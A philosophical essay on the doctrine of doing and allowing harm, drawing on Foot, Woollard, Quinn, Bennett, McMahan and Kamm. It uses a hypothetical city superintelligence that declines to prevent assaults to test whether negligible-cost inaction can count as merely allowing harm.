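# Doing versus Allowing Harm When Prevention Costs the Agent Almost Nothing

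## What do doing, allowing and permitting harm mean?

In moral philosophy, doing harm means being the source of it, as when one person holds another's head under water. Allowing harm means failing to prevent a harm that one could have prevented and did not bring about, as when a strong swimmer stays on the bank while a stranger drowns. Many people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm, other things being equal, a view philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. The modern debate goes back to Philippa Foot's article *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Most of it concerns human beings, for whom preventing harm tends to take time, money or courage.

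A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose one has access to the cameras, phones, doors and vehicles of a large city. It can see every assault coming and could stop them all without hurting anybody, for example by warning the victim, locking a door or sending a patrol car in time. This would use a tiny fraction of its capacity, but it has announced that it will not do it. It attacks nobody and gives attackers no help. The assaults remain crimes, and the police still investigate them using whatever they can find out for themselves.

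This agent permits harm, meaning that it knowingly leaves a wrong unprevented when it could prevent it. Theologians use the word in this sense when they write that God permits sin. In everyday English "permit" can also mean "authorise", but Foot sets that sense aside because it brings in the idea of authority, and the superintelligence has authorised nothing. The superintelligence has also announced a policy of permission, because it has decided in advance about a whole class of harms, whereas a bystander usually decides about a single fight.

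### The constraint and the option

Fiona Woollard, who has written a book defending the doctrine, finds two separate claims in it, and *Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reproduces both. The first is a constraint, a moral bar on doing harm even when it would produce a better outcome. In general, a person may not do harm even to avoid allowing a greater harm. The second is an option, a moral freedom not to prevent a harm, usually because preventing it would require some sacrifice. If the sacrifice is large enough, a person may allow the harm, though avoiding the same sacrifice would not excuse doing that harm.

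Foot's article contains the pair of cases that most later writers start from. In one, rioters hold five hostages and demand that a judge find the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. In both cases the choice is between one life and five, yet most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea that the judge might frame an innocent person.

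Foot doubts that the corruption of justice explains the difference between the two cases, because she finds it no less horrifying for a private individual to kill an innocent person and pass him off as the criminal. She instead distinguishes negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver has only negative duties to weigh, since he will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty towards the innocent man and a positive duty towards the hostages, whom the rioters are threatening. Foot thinks the duty to help is generally weaker, so the constraint forbids the judge to kill one man to rescue five.

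In her versions of the cases, neither the judge nor the driver stands to lose anything, so illustrating the option requires a small change. Suppose the mob offers to take the judge's own life in exchange for the hostages. He would be a hero if he agreed, but on the ordinary view he does nothing wrong if he refuses, even though five people he could have saved will die. Now suppose the driver is the one in danger. The track ahead of him is empty but ends at a broken bridge, and he can survive only by turning onto a track where a man is working. He is not permitted to turn. Both men stand to lose their lives, but this excuses the judge for allowing five deaths and does not excuse the driver for doing harm to one man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that the intuitions behind the constraint and the option are independent, since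 thinking it wrong to kill one person to save two is different from thinking it not wrong to keep one's own life when giving it up would save two.

In 1986 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged Foot's explanation of the tram case by giving the choice to a bystander. If the bystander does nothing, he only allows five deaths, and if he turns the trolley he kills someone, yet many people still find turning it acceptable. Thomson later changed her mind. She argued in 2008 that few of us would turn the trolley on to ourselves if we could, so we are not entitled to turn it on to a stranger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh treat the trolley as a further puzzle for people who already accept the doctrine, to take up once they have settled whether the distinction matters at all. That seems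 right, and a cleaner pair of cases is available.

Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2024) describes a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she notices a third, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops for him, her two passengers will die, so she may drive on. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and she can get through in time only by pushing it towards Charlie. Almost nobody thinks she may do that, although the men, the boulder and the number of deaths are the same in both.

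Unlike in all of these cases, the superintelligence in the city can stop an assault without injuring anyone. No constraint forbids it to intervene, so any defence of its inaction modelled on the judge who keeps his own life has to rest on an option. Foot's remarks on bad men are also relevant, since other people commit the assaults. She writes that the duty to refrain from injuring is stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring, but that the duty to stop them is still very strict.

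Some philosophers reject the whole scheme. Kagan (1991), in *Précis of The limits of morality*, describes his book as an attack on two beliefs of ordinary morality, that there are limits to the sacrifices morality can require and that some acts are forbidden even when they would promote the overall good. These beliefs roughly correspond to the option and the constraint. Woollard thinks that without the distinction between doing and allowing harm, morality would have to become either far more permissive than people suppose, allowing us to kill to protect our personal projects, or far more demanding, requiring constant sacrifice to save strangers.

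### Four distinctions to set aside

People who ask whether somebody did or merely allowed a harm often mean to ask a different question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing lists four such questions, and all four come up in the city.

Whether an agent does or allows harm is a separate question from whether the agent intends it. A driver who runs a woman over without noticing has killed her without meaning to. Someone who lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune has allowed a death and intended it. The superintelligence allows the assaults whether it regrets them, is indifferent to them, or secretly wants them so that the city will beg for its help. As Foot observed, one can let a person die because one wants him dead, and one can kill a man, as the tram driver does, without aiming at his death. The doctrine of double effect deals with intention, and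 holds that an agent may sometimes bring about, as a foreseen side effect, a harm that it may not aim at as an end or as a means.

Differences in effort can also confuse the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Refraining from killing is usually easier than saving a life, but not always. Throwing a life preserver takes no effort, while holding back from killing someone who has treated the agent appallingly may take a great deal. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the brakes of a light vehicle have failed, and the driver has to hold tight to a tree to keep the vehicle from running into a pedestrian. So the superintelligence is not the source of the assaults merely because it could stop them very easily. Ease bears on whether the agent has an excuse, which is a separate matter.

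Making a harm certain also differs from making it possible or probable. In discussions of why God lets evil happen, people sometimes say that God only allowed a murder and did not make it occur. According to the encyclopedia entry, this remark is best understood as a point about probability, because raising the chance of a murder to 1 differs from raising it from 0 to something below 1. The entry accepts that this difference matters morally, but it is not the difference between doing and allowing harm. A poisoner kills her victim even if there was a 20% chance that the doses would fail. The only person who can water a plant guarantees its death by leaving it dry, but still only allows it to die. Likewise, a superintelligence that foresees an assault with near certainty and doesn't intervene has still only allowed it. If the announcement emboldens attackers and assaults become more frequent,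 the superintelligence has contributed to the increase, and "allow" may no longer cover everything it has done.

Finally, the distinction between doing and allowing is sometimes confused with a judgment about blame. "I only let it happen" can sound like a partial excuse, and the way people classify cases suggests that many of them do build a moral judgment into the words. But if killing were worse than letting die by definition, the doctrine would be trivially true. There are also counterexamples: parents who do not feed their children allow something appalling, and people who kill in self-defence may do nothing wrong. Foot notes that the law will convict a man of murder for starving his child to death, just as it will for poisoning the child. The doctrine concerns how good a reason an agent needs for doing or allowing harm. An agent that allows a grave harm for no good reason may be as much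 at fault as one that does it, so classifying the superintelligence's conduct as allowing leaves open how bad that conduct is.

### Cost to the preventer and cost to everyone else

A person's reason for not preventing a harm can be a loss to herself or a loss to others, and Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* has an example of each. In the first, Bob is drowning in a river, and you would die if you jumped in to save him. You may let him drown, but you may not push him in to save yourself. In the second, a rescuer can save either George or both Fred and Frieda from a fire. She may leave George in order to save the larger number, but she may not run him over on the way to the other two. Her reason for leaving George is that Fred and Frieda would otherwise be left in the fire, and she might lose nothing herself either way.

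Loss to the rescuer and loss to other people can each justify allowing a harm that neither could justify doing. Your own life is yours to risk, so you may still choose to jump in after Bob. But Fred's and Frieda's lives are not the rescuer's to give away, and Foot takes it as obvious that one must save the greater number. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a short reply that followed Foot's article in the same journal. Suppose a doctor gives the whole of a scarce drug to one patient who needs it all, when a fifth of it would have saved each of five others. On her view, none of the five can claim that he was owed the drug, and the doctor has wronged nobody.

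In *The Appeal to Cost* (1989), Kagan suggests measuring a cost to the agent by how much it reduces the agent's ability to promote its own interests. Richard Marshall asked Woollard which specific costs one must bear to save a child drowning in a pond. She answered that one must go in even if it means ruining a suit or missing a meeting worth £10,000, and even if the rescue would almost certainly end in broken legs. But she thought one need not give up one's life or suffer permanent major damage to the body and, more tentatively, that one need not deliberately break one's own legs first.

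The superintelligence's cost is far smaller than any on that list. It is negligible, meaning too small to excuse the agent for allowing the harm, and in this example even the total cost of preventing every assault in the city is negligible.

Even if prevention is almost no burden to the agent, it can burden other people. The city might have to live under constant watch, its police might get out of the habit of doing their work, and the superintelligence might make mistakes about who was about to hit whom. Everyone would come to depend on the goodwill of a single agent. These burdens might be small or very large, and we can't tell which from the phrase "negligible cost".

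### Why the question arises

Religious thinkers have long asked why an all-powerful and perfectly good God does not stop every murder. Philosophy Now's *Moral Manipulation and the Problem of Evil* calls the free will defence the most popular reply: God allows people to act in ways that cause suffering because free choice is valuable, and blocking every wrong act would take it away. This reply covers human wrongdoing but does not explain earthquakes. Its modern defenders include Alvin Plantinga, Richard Swinburne and Peter van Inwagen. *Omission Theodicy* (2025) counts their work among the promising theodicies (accounts of what justifies God in permitting evil) for moral evil. Someone could offer the same reason on behalf of a superintelligence, and a few writers have come close. The essay *The Solved World* objects to a benevolent superintelligence that manages the whole of human life because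 freedom requires that people "could actually choose wrong", and it compares the people managed this way to slaves with a generous master. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, observes that such an agent could take non-coercion as one of its aims. Managing all of human life goes much further than stopping assaults, so the essay's objection may not apply to the city. If it does, the loss of freedom it describes falls on the citizens and hardly at all on the superintelligence. The citizens would not share the loss equally, because if the superintelligence does not intervene, attackers keep their freedom to choose while the people they attack lose some of theirs.

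## How is the line between doing and allowing drawn, and why is it thought to matter?

Most people can tell pushing someone under water from leaving him there without having a theory of the difference. Harder cases call for a test, some feature that every case of doing harm has and every case of merely allowing harm lacks. Causation is an obvious candidate, since a killer causes a death while a bystander only fails to prevent one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that failing to act can seem to cause harm too. Somebody who never waters the houseplants does seem to cause their deaths, and most current theories of causation imply that she does. On the counterfactual theory, roughly, one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it, and the plants would have lived if she had watered them. Ben Bronner reserves the word "cause" for a narrower relation,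 but he counts an agent as causing an outcome in this sense exactly when the agent's behaviour falls on the doing side of the line, so his definition doesn't tell us where the line is.

### Taking the agent away

One family of tests compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. In the simplest version, which Shelly Kagan examines and rejects, we imagine that the agent had never existed. If you hold a man's head under water until he drowns, he would have lived had you never existed, so you killed him. If you fail to rescue a man who is already drowning, he would have died anyway, so you only allowed his death. The test gets both cases right, but Kagan describes one in which it fails. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs for food from his elder brother, who is now king. The elder brother refuses, and the younger starves. If the elder brother had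 never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed his brother, when he only let him starve.

Alan Donagan's 1977 version avoids this result. He asked what would have happened if the agent had left the course of nature alone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean something like being asleep or in a trance at the time. A sleeping king would also give his brother no food, so the king counts as allowing the death. Jonathan Bennett objected with the case of Henry, who has a muscular spasm he can barely control. If Henry lets the spasm run its course, his hand will jerk up, hit a button and set off an alarm, so he holds his hand down. In a trance he would have set off the alarm, so under Donagan's test Henry counts as having brought about the silence, although intuitively he has only refrained from making a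 noise.

These tests also go wrong when someone else is waiting to take the agent's place. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the same victim in the same way at the same time. The victim would have died without Franz, but Franz plainly killed him. Woollard thinks such failures come from an assumption that all the tests in this family share, that an agent who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. Philosophers of causation know many cases in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect, and they don't conclude that the earlier cause did nothing. Woollard's diagnosis seems right to me for the Franz case, but it doesn't help with Henry, who does make the difference to whether the alarm sounds.

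Bennett thought that a tempting moral argument behind the tests was confused. The argument is that you aren't responsible for something bad that happens in a world without you, so you can't become responsible in a world that is the same except that you are standing there. He replied that an agent who doesn't exist or can't act exercises no agency, so the outcome shows nothing about its conduct. But an agent who could have prevented the harm and chose not to has exercised its agency, and the harm is a consequence of that choice. The superintelligence in the city could truthfully say that the assaults would have happened if nobody had built it. If Bennett is right, this shows at most that it allowed the assaults, not that it had nothing to do with them.

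### Bennett's square

Bennett's own test compares what the agent did with everything else she could have done at that moment. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, explains the test using a square in which each point stands for one exact way the agent could have moved her body. Any fact about her behaviour takes up the part of the square containing all the movements that would have made it true. "She poured salt on the slug" takes up a tiny part, because hardly any movements amount to pouring salt on a slug, and Bennett calls such a fact positive. "She did not pick up the slug" takes up nearly all of the square, and he calls it negative. An agent does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would have. So salting the slug kills it, but leaving it in the path of a car only allows it to die, since it would also have died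 if she had gone jogging or sat down to read.

Warren Quinn tried Bennett's test on a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. In the first, dust is settling on a tiny electric circuit. If Henry keeps perfectly still, the dust will close the circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If Henry makes any movement, the dust will not settle and Bill will live. Nearly all the ways Henry could behave involve moving and would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by keeping still. In the second case, a motion detector triggers the explosion if Henry moves at all, so Bill survives only if Henry keeps still. Nearly all the ways Henry could behave now lead to Bill's death, so on the same test Henry merely allows the death if he waves an arm.

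Both answers seem the wrong way round, and Quinn added that the moral verdicts do too. Henry may let the dust settle if keeping still is the only way to save five other people, but he may not wave an arm and blow Bill up to save five.

Bennett replied with the case of an agent who finds himself sitting on a patient's chest. Any movement will let her breathe, and if he keeps still she will suffocate. Keeping still here looks like killing, so critics can't dismiss the test just by saying that nobody does anything by doing nothing. He also suggested that we rely on a rule of thumb, that rest means allowing and motion means doing, because situations in which stillness is almost the only route to a bad result are hard to construct. If Henry had to strain against spasms to keep still while the dust settled, Bennett thought, we would be readier to say that he killed Bill. The Henry example is a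 good one, but the man on the chest is a weaker example because his weight is what suffocates the patient. A defender of almost any account could say that a body pressing on someone's lungs is doing harm whether or not it moves.

Howard-Snyder raised a different objection with a case in which an assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows he could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor. Bennett's account implies that Sassan merely let Victor die, because most of the ways he could have behaved would also have left Victor dead. Bennett replied that Victor would have died slightly later in most of those ways, and Howard-Snyder then changed the timing so that Baxter's bullet would kill Victor at exactly the same moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia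 of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard has a better repair. She would ask whether most ways of moving would have kept the relevant fact about Sassan true, rather than whether Victor would still have died. Most ways of moving do not include pulling the trigger, so Sassan counts as doing harm. Her repair does not change the results in the dust and motion detector cases, since Henry keeps still in only a tiny fraction of the ways he could have behaved.

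Bennett considered his test the best available, but thought that the line it draws has no moral importance. He argued that it can hardly matter in itself how many other ways of behaving would have had the same result. He thought people commonly see killing as worse than failing to save because killing is usually easier to avoid, and we blame people more for harms they could easily have avoided. He saw no moral difference when the effort is equal.

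### Sequences and contributions

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing from allowing by how an agent is related to the particular sequence of events that leads to a harm. He can initiate the sequence, for example, by pushing a boulder down a hill. He can sustain it when it would otherwise have stopped, by freeing the boulder when it sticks on a ledge. He can enable it, by rolling away a rock that would have halted the boulder. Or he can forbear to prevent it, by watching the boulder go past when he could have blocked it. For Foot, initiating and sustaining are doing harm, while enabling and forbearing to prevent are allowing it.

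Enabling harm is a way of allowing it, and it usually takes an action, so allowing harm isn't the same as doing nothing. Foot held that an omission can also count as doing. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and it would be odd to say that he allowed something else to spoil it.

Quinn objected to Foot's account with the case of a helpful man who regularly refuels an elderly neighbour's furnace. One day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. He has let the neighbour die, but the fatal sequence that Foot's account appears to require does not seem to have been under way when he left. Woollard answers that the timing doesn't matter. The mountain rescue worker who leaves Charlie on the hillside allows his death whether she drives past while the boulder is rolling or several hours before. The sequence must instead be suitably independent of the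 agent, as the cold is independent of the helpful man. Independence is hard to define, though, because any harm that an agent does or allows depends in some way on the agent's behaviour. In *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, Woollard (2008) had already judged Foot's account promising but incomplete.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, proposed a rival account based on the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, the one that best explains it without going through another contribution. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is a failure to act, the agent allows harm. The rescue worker who drives on is acting, but her driving explains Charlie's death only by explaining why she didn't free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore not freeing him, so she allows his death. If she instead pushes the boulder at him, her most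 direct contribution is the push, so she does harm. The account also deals easily with Sassan, who does harm because his most direct contribution to Victor's death is pulling a trigger, whatever Baxter would have done.

Quinn counts some people who don't act at all as doing harm. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save several people from drowning, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn says that you kill the person on the track, because the train is carrying out your purpose and so its action counts as yours. On his view, if you had left the brake alone for some unrelated reason, and would not have minded if someone else had pulled it, you would only have allowed the death. I find this hard to accept as an account of doing. Two passengers could both leave the brake alone, and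 only one would count as killing, because of what he wanted from the train. Quinn's account here makes what an agent does depend on what the agent intends, though the encyclopedia treats these as separate questions.

Bennett complained more generally that Quinn never explains what makes something an action. Without that explanation, it is unclear why failing to help isn't an action, or why pushing the boulder isn't just a failure to perform the action of leaving it where it is. Woollard suggests that the older tests can help if we apply them to the agent's contribution. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that Sassan pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. If he makes a daisy chain and leaves the killing to Baxter, his contribution is that he did not stop Baxter. That would be true even if he had never existed, so it is an inaction.

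### Taking away a safety net

Foot and Quinn disagree about someone who removes a barrier that would have stopped a harm. On the usual reading of Foot, this person enables the harm and so merely allows it. On Quinn's account, this person does harm, because their most direct contribution to it is an action. McMahan's examples of such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* suggest that neither answer is always right.

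Withdrawing aid can seem to be killing in some cases and letting die in others. Suppose someone jumps from the top of a burning building and a firefighter sets up a self-standing net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he surely kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net because more people are jumping from another building, he seems only to let the jumper die. In McMahan's village case, your accountant is about to sign away 10% of your income because of a misunderstanding, and the money will save the lives of people in a remote, impoverished village. You telephone and tell him not to. Most people would say that you let the villagers die, not that you killed them, although you performed an action and they died because of it.

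According to McMahan, someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm if and only if he provided the barrier and it either needs more from him to sustain it or isn't working yet. In such cases, he is breaking off aid he was in the middle of giving. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. The firefighter provided his, but it hasn't caught anybody yet, so he allows harm. The villagers have not yet received any money, so you allow harm as well.

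Woollard changes the village case so that McMahan's test gives the wrong answer. Your money is now in a bank account that pays its interest to the villagers every month, and they have been feeding themselves on it for over a year. This aid is already working and needs nothing more from you. If you take the money out, you still seem only to be letting them go hungry, though she adds that you may owe them some notice. On her view, what matters is that the money is yours. The test also has difficulty with an executioner who pulls a lever to open the trapdoor beneath a man with a noose around his neck. If the executioner happens to own the trapdoor, then he provided the barrier between the man and the drop, and one could say that the barrier needs the continued use of his property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test may then imply that he merely allows the man to hang.

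Samuel Rickless thinks motives are distorting our judgment, since the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is trying to save lives. He holds that every removal of a barrier is an allowing, including the removal of the net. He treats the gallows as different because the man was in no danger until the lever moved. Woollard replies with a version in which the motive stays the same. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife Violet, who is trapped in a building nearby. Woollard thinks he may take away his own net, because he would only be letting the jumper die, but may not take away a net that belongs to the jumper, because he would be doing harm.

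Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry with Gerhard Øverland instead put the removal of barriers in a third category, though they disagree about how bad it is. For Hanser, preventing someone from being saved is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but it is worse if the means of rescue did not belong to the agent. Barry and Øverland place it between doing and allowing harm, so an agent has to bear more to avoid enabling a harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. In a 2014 study, Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland reported that ordinary people also treat removing a barrier as distinct from both doing and allowing harm.

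### Woollard's substantial facts

Woollard tries to complete Foot's account by saying which facts belong to a harmful sequence and which are only background. In Woollard's main examples, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once, and Victor is stuck in the path of a boulder. If the boulder is blocking the road and Bob pushes it down the slope onto Victor, he does harm. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob declines to drive his car into its path, he allows harm. If Bob's car is parked where it would stop the boulder and he drives it away to get to the hospital, Woollard says that he allows harm, but that he does harm if the car is Victor's.

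She calls a fact substantial if it is by nature fit to be part of a sequence. Positive facts are substantial, for instance that a boulder is rolling down a hill. Negative facts, for instance that there is no wall in its way, are normally only conditions. An agent does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence and does not bear on the harm solely through a mere condition. That Bob drove his own car away is a positive fact, but it bears on Victor's death solely through the absence of a barrier, since driving away would have made no difference to Victor if the boulder had been too big for any car to stop.

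Woollard adds that the absence of a barrier counts as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim. This gives the right answer when the car is Victor's, because Bob has taken away Victor's own protection. The same rule covers someone who removes another man's parachute before a jump, and both versions of Violet's rescue. Guns needed a further amendment. In most guns, a catch called the sear holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way. A gunman who owns his gun would therefore seem to be removing a barrier of his own. Woollard answers that the sear is part of the threat as well as a barrier to it, because without something holding back the spring there would be no pressure to fire the bullet.

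In her later book, Woollard allows other negative facts into the sequence if they are contrary to what we normally presuppose. This is how she explains Foot's missing actor, since audiences presuppose that actors turn up. Blair (2015) attacks this point in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of the book. Soldiers sometimes use a bomb that kills by sucking the oxygen out of the air. The absence of oxygen is a negative fact, and in most places it is contrary to what we presuppose. In a war zone where such bombs have been going off for years, it no longer is. It would follow that someone who detonates one there merely allows people to suffocate, which can't be right. In another of Blair's cases, someone pushes a car at the top of a slope, setting off a landslide that washes away the one rock that could have stopped the car before the cliff. The absence of the rock seems to break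 the sequence of positive facts. Woollard replied that the driver's death would still depend on the push if something else had moved the rock, which answers the landslide case. Blair then asks about a stabbing, where the death depends on blood not reaching the brain. If the lack of blood had not depended on the stabbing, the death would not have either.

The bomb case looks to me like the most serious of these objections, because whether someone does harm shouldn't depend on how used to it people are. Woollard's claim about belongings doesn't rely on presuppositions, and Blair's objection doesn't defeat it. Woollard accepts its odd result that we must know who owns the car before we know what Bob did to Victor. On her view, the distinction is fundamentally between behaviour that intrudes on another person and behaviour that doesn't, and ownership helps determine whether something is an intrusion.

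### Why the line might matter

Drawing a line between doing and allowing doesn't explain why the line matters. In a passage reproduced on the web page *doing and allowing*, McMahan considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. If you refuse to kill, one more life is lost, with all the good it would have held, and McMahan finds it hard to believe that how you acted on that one occasion could matter more than that life. Comparing pairs of cases won't settle whether it does, because some pairs, such as the mountain rescue, seem to show a moral difference, and others, such as James Rachels's two cousins in the bath, seem to show none. Foot's ranking of negative duties above positive ones, which she also put in terms of rights, doesn't settle it either. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard accepts the ranking but thinks it only restates the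 intuition, because it doesn't explain why rights against interference should be stronger than rights to aid.

Quinn tried to explain why rights not to be killed are stronger than rights to be saved. He first ruled out the opposite ranking, on which we should kill two people if this would save one. But once the two are in danger of death, they also have rights to be saved, and together these outweigh the right of the one. (Alan Strudler and David Wasserman have criticised this step.) Quinn then considered a morality in which the two kinds of right are equally strong. He imagined a person trapped on a road, where others could save lives by running him over. If we may kill him whenever others would gain more than he loses, he is safe only when his loss would be greater. His own say over what happens to him then makes no difference, because comparing the losses and gains would have protected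 him anyway. Quinn concluded that his body "seems rather to belong to the human community", which may use it as it sees fit. For his body to be his, he must be able to refuse its use even when others' needs are greater.

Howard-Snyder replied that other ways of dividing up rights would do just as well. We could separate the rights of children from those of adults, or rights over the upper half of the body from rights over the lower half, and give one set priority whenever they conflict. Someone would then have a say that could hold out against the general good. These divisions are silly, but she could find nothing in Quinn's argument that rules them out, and she called it a "funny sort of defense" of rights against interference. The objection is a good one, because Quinn shows that if my body is mine, some of my claims over it must hold out against the general good, but he doesn't show that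 the claim not to be harmed is the one that must.

Woollard tries to fill this gap by drawing on Frances Kamm, who compares a driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian with one who swerves into a tree to save somebody's life. The first driver makes an effort so as not to impose on the pedestrian, while the second bears an imposition for the sake of the person in danger. Woollard distinguishes two kinds of imposition. Causal imposition occurs when one person's behaviour reaches, through a chain of substantial facts, something that belongs to another. Normative imposition occurs when morality requires a person to put his body or belongings at the service of another person's need.

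For something to belong to me, she argues, I need protection against both. She borrows from A. M. Honoré's account of legal ownership, which includes a right to possess a thing without interference and a right to use it. A car isn't really mine if other people may drive it away or take it apart whenever they need to, or if I must hand it over whenever someone else could do more good with it. But nobody has to maintain my things for me. If a rainstorm soaks me while you stand beside me with a spare umbrella, you have not infringed my authority over my body. So ownership requires a bar on doing harm and a freedom to allow it, which together make up the doctrine. Her answer to Howard-Snyder is that dividing rights between the upper and lower halves of the body would not protect anything as mine.

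An opponent could say that our bodies stand to us in a relation much like belonging, but one that makes no distinction between doing and allowing harm. Woollard thinks no such relation could work. If others were as strictly bound to prevent harm to my body as to refrain from harming it, my authority would extend to their bodies, and theirs to mine, and none of us would be free to use our own bodies, which we need for everything we do. The protection she has in mind is not absolute. If someone has a heart attack in front of me, I may have to drive him to hospital even if this will seriously damage my car, but the car is still mine. As she says, her argument fails if nothing belongs to anybody, but she thinks it very implausible that even a person's own body doesn't belong to that person. Most readers will agree with her more readily about bodies than about money.

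Kamm's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, rests on two features of every case of letting someone die. The victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and helping him would have interfered with the agent. A man you leave in the river loses years that he could have had only through you, whereas a man you push in loses years that he already had without you. Kamm thinks that people have a stronger claim, relative to a given agent, to what they have independently of that agent's present efforts. She adds that some killings may share both features and, if so, are no worse than letting die. Suppose a man stays alive only by drawing on your blood, and you can free yourself only by killing him. If killing him is easier to justify, the explanation is that he loses only life he was getting through you.

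Samuel Scheffler argues that our practice of holding one another responsible commits us to some distinction between doing and allowing, whichever account of it turns out to be correct. To hold myself to a moral requirement, I must see myself as having to regulate my conduct, which is something I do rather than allow. So I already give special importance to what I do. He then argues that the requirements themselves must give it importance too. A morality that required only that we make the best use of every opportunity to affect what happens would have us view our own agency, and everyone else's, as an instrument for producing good outcomes. But we blame people because they deserve it, and whether they deserve it doesn't depend on whether blaming them would do any good. Ben Bradley and Michael Stocker have criticised the argument. Even if it succeeds, it supports only some distinction of this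 kind and doesn't establish how much harder doing harm should be to justify than allowing it.

### The victim's claims and the agent's own

Some of these reasons rest on a claim that the victim has. Quinn argues that my body is mine, Woollard that people are protected against causal imposition, and Kamm that a person has a stronger claim to what he has without the agent's help. Reasons of this kind explain the constraint against doing harm, and they apply whoever is about to do the harm. Kamm has observed that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can.

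Other reasons rest on what belongs to the agent, whether body, belongings or life. These reasons, which include Woollard's protection against normative imposition and Kamm's point that requiring a rescue interferes with the rescuer, explain the option to allow harm. Scheffler's argument fits neither group well. It is about agents, but it would apply even to one with no body or property and nothing to lose, as long as we could hold that agent responsible.

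Woollard considers the worry that her defence is really two separate arguments. She replies that both kinds of imposition involve one person intruding on another's sphere. This is true, but her own example of a tree shows how easily one argument can apply without the other. Most people think it harder to justify destroying a rare and beautiful tree than letting it be destroyed. Because a tree has no authority over itself, she explains this wholly by the agent's permission to refuse to make sacrifices for it. Cutting the tree down is not a refusal of that kind. Since the tree has no claim, there is also no constraint, and the agent may cut down one rare tree to save several.

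*Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects to the reasons for the distinction between doing and allowing that appeal to the victim. It argues that the distinction is not, in the right way, important to the people who stand to be harmed. Charlie dies whether the boulder was already rolling or somebody pushed it, and he might reasonably care more about being crushed than about what set the boulder moving. Quinn could answer that Charlie also has an interest in whether other people may use up his life without asking him. This seems to me a real interest, though perhaps a small one compared with his interest in not dying.

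Even if Quinn is right, the victim's claims give nobody a reason to stand by. On Kamm's view, the drowning man has a weaker claim to help, but it is still a claim, and a bystander who leaves him in the river needs a competing reason. That reason could be what the rescue would take from the bystander's own body, belongings or life, or from other people.

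## Can an agent that is always active and can stop anything merely allow harm?

A bystander can let a man drown by sitting still. Several tests for allowing harm rely on this kind of inactivity, because they depend on what would have happened if the agent had been asleep or had never existed. But theists traditionally hold that God keeps the world in existence at every moment, so if he did nothing there would be no world for the harm to happen in. A superintelligence that drives a city's buses and runs its traffic lights is never idle either, and switching it off for a minute would cause accidents. If such agents cannot be inactive, perhaps they cannot merely allow anything.

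### Acting all the time

Many theists reply to the problem of evil by saying that God does no evil and only allows it. Lim (2017), in *Doing, allowing, and the problem of evil*, answers that the best-known accounts of the distinction between doing and allowing have serious difficulties, which get worse when we apply them to God. We can imagine a human who is asleep or in a trance, but Lim thinks we can make sense of God's not performing some act only by imagining God "performing a different action". If allowing a murder means being inactive while it happens, then on this view God never allows one.

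But human beings are also nearly always doing something else. The mountain rescue worker who leaves Charlie in the path of the boulder is driving the whole time, yet on Quinn's account she only allows his death. So an agent can be constantly active and still allow harm. Lim's argument is a problem for tests that imagine the agent in a trance, such as Donagan's, but not for Quinn's.

Kulesa (2023) makes a similar reply in *The doing/allowing distinction in the divine context*. God might simply observe an event, and "God does not perform this act" need only mean that God could have performed it and didn't. This seems right, but it shows only that God can omit to act. Theists also need to show that God contributes to a murder only by omission, which is harder if he made the murderer and keeps him alive.

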